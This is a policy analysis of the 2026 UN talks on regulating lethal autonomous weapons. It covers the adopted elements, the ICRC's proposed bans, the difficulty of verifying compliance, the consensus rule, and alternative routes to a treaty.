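Governments disagreed over what to call these requirements. The United States rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control" in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement it delivered three days before the adoption. The adopted phrase is "control and human judgement", which a government could read as letting software exercise control once a person has made the judgement.

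According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had also asked whether a person must control the weapon directly while it selects and attacks a target, or can do so beforehand. Italy's delegate described the adopted answer as control exercised "directly or indirectly". Limits set before launch could therefore be enough, so the ship's gun would stay legal, as would many drones that search for their own targets.

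The remaining elements concern testing, legal review and responsibility. In a legal review, a government's own lawyers check whether its forces could use a new weapon lawfully. The December draft said states "should" also test weapons realistically, train operators, and take measures against biased data and people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. Stop Killer Robots wanted all these safeguards to be legal duties, and pointed out that legal reviews are already required under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Turkey, which has not joined that protocol, stated for the record that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations.

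France and the United States both said that the group had not settled how states should review modified weapons. If a software update needs no new review, a state could approve a drone with target lock and then update it to pick its own targets.

Earlier drafts had also required weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. "Traceable" meant roughly that investigators could reconstruct how an attack came about. Brazil and Cuba said the final version dropped these words. Mexico wanted firmer rules on testing and bias. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said every delegation had made difficult concessions and that the work was not complete.

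### What the Red Cross and the campaigners would add

The ICRC's main addition is a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an antipersonnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person. This would presumably include a drone that homes in on a soldier's mobile phone, since the phone is a target only because of who is carrying it.

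In its working paper, the ICRC says it can hardly imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violating the legal protections of civilians and of wounded or surrendering soldiers. A fighter who is a lawful target when the drone takes off may have dropped his rifle by the time it arrives, and the law then protects him. The ICRC also expects police forces and criminals to acquire these weapons if armies develop them. Police may generally use lethal force only as a last resort, which requires judging how a particular person is behaving at that moment.

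Its other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Many other objects are lawful targets only temporarily. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers. A drone sent to destroy the bus might arrive after the troops have left. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it was no longer there by July 2026.

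The following table applies both sets of rules to five weapons.

| Weapon | September 2026 elements | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Warship's missile-defence gun | Allowed, with conditions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Drone that searches for tanks | Allowed, with conditions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Drone that searches for buses carrying troops | Allowed if the commander can keep the attack lawful | Prohibited |
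| Drone that searches for people | Allowed if the commander can keep the attack lawful | Prohibited |
| Drone sent to kill one person whom its operator has chosen | Probably outside the definition | Probably outside the definition |

The two sets of rules differ in the third and fourth rows, which cover most of the weapons that campaigners fear. The elements could have allowed Kokhanovsky's ten quadcopters if no civilians were nearby, but the ICRC's ban would apply even then. That makes the ban easier to understand but harder for armies to accept.

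Human Rights Watch wanted the same ban but told delegates that the ban could wait for treaty negotiations. In the meantime, it wanted them to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger version, but they adopted a weaker one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that after the November conference the ICRC again called for prohibitions on weapons that target people and on unpredictable weapons.

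### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said the weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States has been more willing to discuss details, but it argues that existing law does not require fixed standards of human control and that such standards could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons.

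The argument for this is sensible. The law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and the legality of a weapon depends on what it does to people, so the law still applies when new weapons are invented. A special rule might forbid the more humane robots that Arkin hopes for. And a government that already ignores the law of war is unlikely to obey an extra protocol.

The ICRC replies that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". For instance, the law requires a commander to take feasible precautions but does not specify how long a drone may search before the commander's information is too old. Austria's delegate warned that governments would answer such questions differently, which could undermine the law. The ICRC adds that clear rules would also help manufacturers avoid expensive redesigns.

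States have also banned specific weapons without first settling whether general law already covered them. In 1995, lawyers disagreed about whether it covered blinding lasers, and the protocol banning those weapons made the disagreement much less important. A soldier can apply "do not use this weapon" more easily than "do not use this weapon if the expected harm to civilians is excessive".

Russia's argument is weakest as an answer to the fear of an arms race. Humanitarian law limits how armies fight, but not how many lawful weapons they own. Two states could each build a million tank-hunting drones, test and review them properly, and never break the law. The same objection applies to the September elements, which mostly restate that law.

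### Use or development

In April 2018 China told the expert group that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It also defined these weapons very narrowly, as only those that operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed people's expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China was offering to give up little.

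A ban on use alone can protect people. The 1925 ban on using gas weapons let states keep their stocks, and fear of retaliation helped prevent their use in battle. But a government that relies on retaliation has to own the weapon. If each side suspects that the other will ignore the ban in a war, each has a reason to build more, and the treaty does not slow the arms race.

To restrain an arms race, a treaty would have to limit what states produce and possess in peacetime. The December draft did this in part. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, but they could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

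Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes objections to that exception. The chair had taken it from the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions but left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. A state could therefore have kept prohibited weapons for "training" without disclosing how many it had.

In den Bosch deleted the whole paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the matter for future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion that morning, and Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines did so in the afternoon, according to a second United Nations transcript.

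The deleted paragraph covered only weapons that no army could use lawfully. Rivals are mostly competing over weapons they could use lawfully, so keeping the paragraph would not have stopped an arms race. The ICRC's ban would do more because it covers the development of every autonomous weapon that targets people, lawful or not.

A ban on development would be the hardest to apply, because software that finds people from the air can also guide a rescue drone to someone lost in the mountains, and no government will prohibit that. Negotiators could instead prohibit later steps, such as testing the software with a warhead, buying the finished weapon, training troops to use it, or selling it abroad. Those steps involve more people and leave more evidence. A limit on production and possession would therefore be the most promising way to restrain an arms race, if states could check compliance.

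### Why counting weapons proves little

Inspectors can help check a missile treaty by counting missiles, but counting drones would not tell them how many can choose their own targets, because a drone that can may differ from one that can't only in its software.

Inspecting a drone's software would not ensure that the drone stayed compliant, because the owner could change the software after the inspectors left. Engineers could design a chip that reports which program it is running, but the owner could swap the chip.

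Recent work on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns large AI systems rather than autonomous weapons. In the RAND Corporation's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, including security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. The scheme is meant for facilities with thousands of advanced chips, whereas a drone needs one modest computer. Much of the technology also does not exist yet. Of these ideas, whistleblowing is the most applicable to autonomous weapons, because a weapons programme still needs engineers and soldiers who know what the software does.

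Governments in Geneva have proposed much milder steps. In September 2026 the United States suggested, as a way to build confidence, that states voluntarily describe how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. India proposed that states discuss how they are putting the agreed elements into practice. Such exchanges might correct some misunderstandings, but they would not reveal a state that was lying.

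### A record of every attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, suggested a way around the software problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They would not ask a state to prove that its weapons could never act alone. They would ask it to show that a person had authorised each attack. In outline, the scheme works like this:

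1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, what the operator commanded, and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a cryptographic hash. Changing even one pixel of the video would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.
3. The state gives the code to an international organisation and keeps the record itself.
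4. If someone later alleges that a machine chose the target, the organisation asks to see the record of that attack.
5. The organisation calculates the code again. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the record since the state submitted the code.

This would work even with jamming, as long as the operator chose the target before the link failed. A drone with target lock could comply because the record would show the operator marking the target, but a drone that found its target after losing contact could not.

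The organisation could also check a random sample of attack records instead of waiting for allegations. If 1% of the recorded attacks had no genuine authorisation, and inspectors could recognise any false record, checking 100 records would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The code shows that a record hasn't changed since it was submitted, but the record may have been false from the start. An army could film a soldier pressing a button while the drone chose its own target. It could also submit nothing for its autonomous attacks, and random checks would never find them. Inspectors would then need other evidence that an attack had happened, such as wreckage, and would have to establish whose drone it was.

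Even a genuine record might show little human judgement. An officer might have approved a target after half a second, which would satisfy a rule that a person must authorise each attack but not most campaigners' idea of meaningful human control. Because the records exist only once a weapon has attacked something, they provide no information about what a state is stockpiling in peacetime. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme therefore suits a ban on use much better than a limit on possession, which is what would be needed to restrain an arms race.

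The July 2026 draft included a traceability requirement that could have been a small first step towards such records. It would have been the most useful part of the text for an investigator, but governments dropped it.

### Inspection and military secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspected state must reveal enough to prove it is not cheating, but not so much that a rival can use the information to defeat it. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement.

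They found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. By their estimate, these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's leaders had reason to fear that whatever inspectors saw would help the United States attack them.

Autonomous weapons make the problem unusually severe because the files that would reveal cheating often contain military secrets too. An inspector who can read a drone's recognition software may learn which shapes and heat patterns it looks for. A rival with that knowledge could disguise its tanks or make decoys that the drone would attack. According to the United Nations, Turkey said on the day of the adoption that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. The United States, China and Russia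 seem unlikely to be more willing to share them.

Gubrud and Altmann's codes ease the difficulty, since they reveal nothing until the organisation asks for a particular record. Inspectors could also wait several months before opening records, by which time the tactics in them would be out of date. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already accept similar limits, since a state may cover sensitive equipment while they look for evidence of chemical weapons. But each of these protections also gives a state that cheats more time or more ways to hide violations.

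### How much detection is enough

Verification can deter cheating even if it is imperfect, as long as a state expects cheating to do it more harm than good. Suppose a state gains 1 unit by cheating and inspectors catch it with probability *p*. If caught, it suffers *s* units of harm from sanctions, lost allies or a rival's response. The expected harm is *p* × *s*, so the state complies only if *p* × *s* is greater than 1.

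With *s* = 3 and *p* = 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1 from cheating, so the state cheats. It complies once the chance of detection exceeds one in three; at *p* = 0.5, for example, the expected penalty is 1.5. A heavier penalty can make up for weak inspection. If *s* were 10, a 20% chance of detection would be enough.

War makes cheating on an autonomous weapons treaty harder to deter because it raises the gain. If a state is losing its piloted drones to jamming and the gain from cheating rises to 4, a penalty of 3 will not deter it, even if inspectors are certain to catch it. The penalty may also shrink, because a state already under attack and sanctions has less to lose.

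The other is false accusation, because wreckage like the Molniya's may not show how a drone chose its target. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat half the time but also wrongly accuse an honest state 20% of the time, with the same loss of 3. An honest state then loses 0.6 on average. A cheat gains 1 and loses 1.5, for a net loss of 0.5, which is slightly better than being honest. A detection rate of *p* = 0.5, which looked good enough before, no longer deters cheating. Negotiators would need inspectors who can tell the two kinds of drone apart, because frequent accusations alone would not make compliance the better choice.

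The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values of *p* and *s*. A small state could face a severe penalty, but the penalty for a permanent member of the UN Security Council, which can veto UN sanctions against itself, would depend mostly on what its rivals did.

### Could a treaty work without inspectors?

In 2020, Jones answered concerns about verification on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, arguing that the Biological Weapons Convention did good even though it has no inspectors. The institute can fairly say that a legal ban changes what companies will sell, what scientists will work on and what smaller states will buy; most governments do not cheat on treaties whenever they could get away with it.

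The convention, however, is a poor guide to what happens between serious rivals. The Soviet Union's secret programme had run for well over a decade when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed its scale. In 2001, the United States rejected a system of inspections that negotiators had drafted for the convention. American officials argued that inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats, which is very close to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

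Armies also have less reason to want biological weapons than autonomous ones, because biological weapons are of little use on a battlefield. A bomb filled with anthrax is proof of a violation wherever it is found, but a drone with a camera and a warhead is not.

An unverified treaty could reduce the number of countries that build autonomous weapons and stigmatize the weapons. It could do much less to reassure each of two rivals that the other has stopped building them, and without that reassurance their security dilemma remains.

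### Armed groups

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office warned before the November conference that armed groups and criminal organisations would find it increasingly easy to obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibited them. Humanitarian law binds armed groups in a civil war, but they do not sign treaties or admit inspectors. A treaty would have to limit their access to weapons through the states around them, and its effect would depend on where a group gets its weapons.

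Some groups receive weapons from a friendly government. A ban on transfers, like the one in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, addresses this directly. Groups also capture or steal weapons, or buy them from corrupt officers, so a treaty could require states to guard their stocks and track their exports. Armenia wanted the elements to cover transfers and the risk that weapons would reach someone other than the intended buyer. India raised the same risk and said that nobody objected to dealing with it, but the session had a day and a half left. The deleted paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling also contained the restriction on transfers.

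A third source is the groups themselves, who can arm commercial drones. A treaty could require governments to make this a crime, as the UN Security Council did in 2004 for armed groups' nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But the parts would remain on sale, because farmers and film crews use them too. Weaver's anti-drone systems would be more useful than a treaty for dealing with home-made weapons.

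## How the UN talks reached their 2026 outcome, and the routes around them

Negotiators cannot write a treaty until governments tell them to. In November 2026 most parties to the CCW wanted to give that instruction, but a few military powers did not, and the consensus rule let them block it.

### Twelve years of talks

Diplomats mainly used the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 to learn about the subject. The expert group that followed agreed in 2019 on 11 guiding principles, which have no legal force. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

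Campaigners had lost patience by the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) described the choice as one between adopting a mandate to negotiate a protocol and moving negotiations elsewhere. The parties did neither, and promised to "intensify" their efforts in 2022. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity.

Some supporters of a treaty were almost relieved. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* found the outcome neither surprising nor troubling, because it cleared the way for a treaty elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots told states that the public and experts would support them if they acted outside the convention. Human Rights Watch (2022) then argued for leaving the convention, blaming the lack of progress on the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines, threats to the participation of outsiders, and the parties' differing purposes.

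But no government convened treaty negotiations. Several hosted regional conferences, and from 2023 the UN General Assembly passed resolutions on the subject. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. A month later the parties gave the expert group three more years, with ten days of meetings a year, to formulate elements of an instrument. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the parties had committed the convention to low ambition for all three years.

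Meanwhile, states struggled even to hold the convention's annual meetings. In 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted its observers, so delegates met informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will.

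The expert group made more progress. Just over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft at the start of its March 2026 session, and over 70 were by the end of the week, partly because a group of African states had joined, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, still thought that, realistically, governments would miss Guterres's deadline, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The group adopted its elements in September. Human Rights Watch (2026) named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened them.

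### What governments asked for in September

A week later, governments met to prepare for the review conference and said what they wanted the group to do next. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records their statements.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and others wanted a mandate to negotiate. Brazil said that just extending the old one was unacceptable. Panama proposed that the group meet for at most five days if it was only going to repeat itself. The ICRC's representative said repeatedly that the old mandate was finished.

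Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. India asked for enough time to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. China said only that it hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Britain, Japan and South Korea praised the group's work and stressed the need to keep everyone together, but did not ask for negotiations.

The United States made the most detailed case for taking longer. It wanted a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups for legal and technical questions, arguing that any instrument would require more detailed work than the elements had. That argument is partly right, because the group had not settled questions such as when a software update requires a new legal review. But Norway pointed out that negotiators could settle such questions as they went, and could call in specialists as they did for an earlier protocol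 on unexploded munitions. A state that is building autonomous weapons also loses nothing if the expert talks continue.

Singapore described a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but said it would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities.

### The week of 16 November

Before the conference opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations, CNA reported. The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

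On the first morning, they could not discuss either. Russia objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, taking part in the debate, and the conference could not adopt an agenda without Russia's agreement. The session stopped before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Six hours later the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia had demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session, and that no other state supported it.

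Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's representative accused the European Union of making politically motivated statements, and promised Thöni Russia's full and constructive support. Delegates carried on informally. On Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. These objections used up much of the five-day conference.

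The headline of that last story turned out to be premature. At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, delegates emerged with a compromise:

- The Group of Governmental Experts has two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.
- It will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.
- The group and the parties will continue to decide by consensus.

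According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and "elaborate" took its place. The UN often uses "elaborate" for writing treaties, so the change matters less than it might seem. In 2019, at Russia's suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding one. Unlike that committee, however, the expert group has not been instructed to write a convention.

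The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, which required the group to formulate elements of an instrument, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group now has to produce the instrument itself. The United States also got two years instead of five, and did not get a commitment that the result would be non-binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". She admitted that others might be disappointed, since Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of the year, but said the path to one was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to an immediate mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Max Tegmark complained of more talk "while these weapons enable atrocities".

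Tegmark is a little unfair, since the group has to deliver a text. But if it fails to, the parties would have to decide by consensus what to do next, and the governments that refused to negotiate in 2026 could refuse again in 2028.

Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from doing its ordinary work of reviewing how well states are carrying out the convention's existing rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) quotes Nakamitsu as calling this "very unfortunate" at a time of increasing conflict.

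### How many states want a treaty

Press reports in November put the number of states in favour at between about 50 and 163. Campaigners have their own totals, such as 130 in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Most of these numbers are compatible because they measure different things.

| States in favour | What they supported | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
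| 47 | A joint statement in September 2026 calling for negotiations within the CCW | United Nations |
| At least 50 | A strict timetable for agreeing on binding rules | WGCU |
| 76, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
| Around 100 | The need to regulate weapons with little or no human oversight | Africanews |
| 130 | A binding instrument, at some point in the past | Stop Killer Robots |
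| 163 | A General Assembly resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations | The Straits Times |

The figure of 70 matters most in Geneva because it counts parties to the convention that were ready to start, and they are a majority of its 128 parties. The figure of 163 is the least useful there because at least 35 of those states are not parties and have no say in the convention's decisions.

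The figure of around 100 is harder to interpret because it depends on how much regulation a government must accept to be counted. Almost every government accepts some, even if only the existing law of war.

NPR's report, published by WGCU, lists France and Germany among the states demanding a strict timetable for binding rules. Their official positions are more cautious. Both joined the 39 parties in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) and appear again in the working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted that November. These states were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

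At the September 2026 meeting, France said that the next mandate "could be" one for negotiations, and that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. In November it sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures. Germany spoke in September of deepening work on "a meaningful instrument" and did not ask for negotiations. Both governments are willing to negotiate, and neither insists on a wholly binding result.

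The 2025 lists of signatories include Finland, which was leaving the mine treaty, but not Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland, which left it for the same reason. They include Pakistan but not India, its stronger rival. Signing commits a government to little, and one that is ready to negotiate may still reject the result. Even so, the pattern suggests that fear of a particular enemy can lead governments to different positions. Some may want to keep their options open, as Poland apparently does, while others may want limits on a neighbour that can outspend them.

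### What the consensus rule rewards

When a party blocks a decision under the consensus rule, the existing situation continues. This is a defeat for states that want a treaty, but close to ideal for a state that is building autonomous weapons and wants no new rules, since it also gets diplomatic credit for still taking part in the talks.

Such a state has a reason to accept a treaty only if blocking it would lead to something worse. Suppose a military power would lose 3 units of advantage under a binding protocol. If it blocked the protocol and the other states left to write a stricter treaty without it, it would lose the equivalent of 2 units through stigma and lower export sales. If it thinks they are 50% likely to do so, its expected loss from blocking is 1 unit. It will therefore block this protocol and accept only one under which it would lose less than 1 unit. This is one reason agreements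 in the CCW tend to be weak.

The numbers are made up, but they show that supporters of a treaty could either increase the stigma or make their own departure from the UN talks more likely. Making departure more likely has been difficult. Campaigners have been urging states to leave since 2021, and the states have stayed, so a government in Moscow or Washington could reasonably put the probability of departure well below 50%.

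Many supporters of a treaty also want to stay in the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate in September but cautioned in the same statement against taking the issue to another forum. Brazil said the CCW offered the best path but that the goal could not wait indefinitely. South Korea and Japan emphasised the participation of the major powers. More states therefore support negotiations than support moving them outside the CCW, and the states that benefit from delay are aware of this.

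Russia calls discussion in other forums "counterproductive". It may sincerely think the CCW has the right experts, but it may also want to keep the issue where it has a veto.

States that want strict rules can also use consensus to block a weak agreement. In 2011 the United States and other large producers of cluster munitions backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older models. By then many countries had joined the 2008 treaty banning nearly all cluster munitions, and about 50 states rejected the weaker protocol because it would have given the newer models legal approval. Supporters of strict rules on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the group produces a text that legitimises the weapons it was meant to restrain.

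The rule's defenders also have a serious argument, which is that the United States and Russia agreed to the working definition of autonomous weapons and to the need for "control and human judgement". A definition accepted only by their critics would be much less useful in a dispute with them. But this justifies the delay only if two more years will produce agreement on something that would change what those states build, and the September elements are not encouraging.

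### A majority vote inside the convention

The CCW has one way to start negotiations without every party's consent. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agree, he must convene a conference, which every state may attend. Stop Killer Robots put the threshold at 65 parties. Since 70 already favour negotiations, supporters could reach it if almost all of them were willing to override the objectors.

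Some governments, as well as campaigners, have raised the idea. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore included it in a paper on options for the September meeting, and Panama said it deserved exploring.

Under Article 8, however, a majority could start negotiations and be unable to finish them. Such a conference must adopt a protocol in the same way that states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus in 1980, and Russia would certainly argue that its veto still applied. The conference might still be useful, because a complete text that a few states had publicly blocked would be easier to take elsewhere than a set of elements.

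### The General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so Stop Killer Robots and others have promoted it as an alternative. Its First Committee, which prepares its disarmament resolutions, has voted on autonomous weapons four times. 164 states voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots) and 163 in 2026.

The resolutions have kept about the same number of votes in favour while becoming more demanding, which is modest progress. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for the negotiations themselves. But the United States, which supported the first two resolutions, voted against the last two. In 2026 Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against, and nine states abstained, among them China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

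An Assembly resolution does not bind states, but the Assembly can adopt a treaty or set up a conference to negotiate one. It has done both, with different results:

- **Arms Trade Treaty, 2013.** Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked this treaty on weapons exports at a conference that required consensus. Within days its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, and Russia did neither.
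- **Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017.** The Assembly convened a conference that voted by majority. It adopted the treaty with 122 votes, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

Autonomous weapons fall between these two cases. The main opponents are leading builders of the weapons, as in 2017. But nearly all of America's European allies boycotted the nuclear talks, while many of them, including some with large arms industries, say they are ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. A treaty made through the Assembly could therefore bind some important producers, though probably not the United States, Russia or Israel.

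The Assembly can also consider matters outside the CCW's remit. In 2025 it adopted a separate resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5 and arranged informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). These exchanges could cover the software that proposes targets to officers, which the talks on autonomous weapons leave out, but they have no mandate to produce rules.

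### A treaty among willing states

States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over mines and, in an effort led by Norway, cluster munitions. In October 1996, after talks under the CCW had produced only weak restrictions on mines, Canada invited other governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997, and 122 of them did. The hosts of such a process can choose its rules, and the final conference on mines allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked the conference for an exception for its mines in Korea and withdrew when the other states refused.

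Human Rights Watch has long argued for this route because willing states can move quickly and do not need to weaken the text for governments that will never sign it. Stop Killer Robots now says that the forum matters less than getting started. South Korea and India object that separate efforts would fragment the rules. Singapore's doubt about a treaty without the major military powers also applies to this route.

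A treaty can affect the main competitors even if they don't join it. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The United States had never joined the treaty banning them, but other countries had made them harder to sell and finance. Such pressure would have less effect on autonomous weapons, because American demand for them is rising and their makers can sell much of the same hardware to civilian customers.

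Members would also have to decide how to fight alongside allies outside the treaty. The cluster-munition treaty allows its members to join operations with countries that still use the weapon. A similar clause for autonomous weapons would let NATO countries join the treaty, but it would also let them benefit from American weapons they had promised not to use.

A treaty among willing states may be acceptable to people whose main objection is moral, or who want to keep the weapons away from smaller armies. But it does little about a race between the United States, China and Russia. It might even remove pressure on them, because the governments that argue hardest for limits would be focused on a different forum.

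### Guidelines and national policies

The American proposal in November was for guidelines. There are already several sets of them, and they have a mixed record.

In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agree to review the legality of their systems, test them, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration prohibits no weapon and has no means of checking compliance. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

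In the same year, the Netherlands and South Korea started another series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague, around 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The major powers at these summits have become less willing to sign as the documents have become more specific, although supporters of guidelines often say that major powers will accept them more readily than a treaty.

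National policy is the other main form of rule that isn't binding internationally. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use in the field. That is a stricter procedure than most countries have published. But the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, which is when a government would most want to skip it. A rival also has little reason to rely on a limit that the US can rewrite so quickly. In June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive in three months.

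Alexander Blanchard, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues against treating binding and non-binding rules as rivals. Several governments agree. Switzerland told the September meeting that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political elements, and Norway said practical guidelines had an important role alongside a treaty. Testing methods change every year, so they suit guidelines that experts can update, while a ban on weapons that target people needs no technical detail and would suit a treaty. Armies could also start following guidelines while diplomats are still arguing about the treaty.

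Governments sometimes offer guidelines instead of binding rules, as the United States did when it proposed to spend five years writing guidelines. Stop Killer Robots has good reason to resist that trade. It would have less reason to resist guidelines that governments adopted while continuing the negotiations, and the November mandate allows for both.

Guidelines might also do more than their critics expect. Scharre and Lamberth argue that legal force makes little difference to compliance. If they are right, a clear political promise not to build drones that hunt people would be better than a binding protocol full of qualifications, though no major military power has offered such a promise.

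### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would need the consent of only those two governments. Officials from the two countries held their first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reports in November 2026 described another exchange between the two governments on human control. Such exchanges may reduce misunderstanding, but they don't limit how many autonomous weapons either side builds.

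Governments find even the principle of human control over nuclear weapons easier to declare than to accept from others. In 2025 Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, although three of them had already promised to maintain such control. The four may have objected to other parts of the text, but governments also tend to prefer commitments they word themselves.

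Rivals have sometimes limited weapons without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded within nine days. Each side could move first because the Cold War was ending and neither depended much on these weapons. The promises included no inspections, and American officials later doubted whether Russia had kept all of them. The United States and China trust each other much less today than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1991, and both expect autonomous weapons to become more useful.

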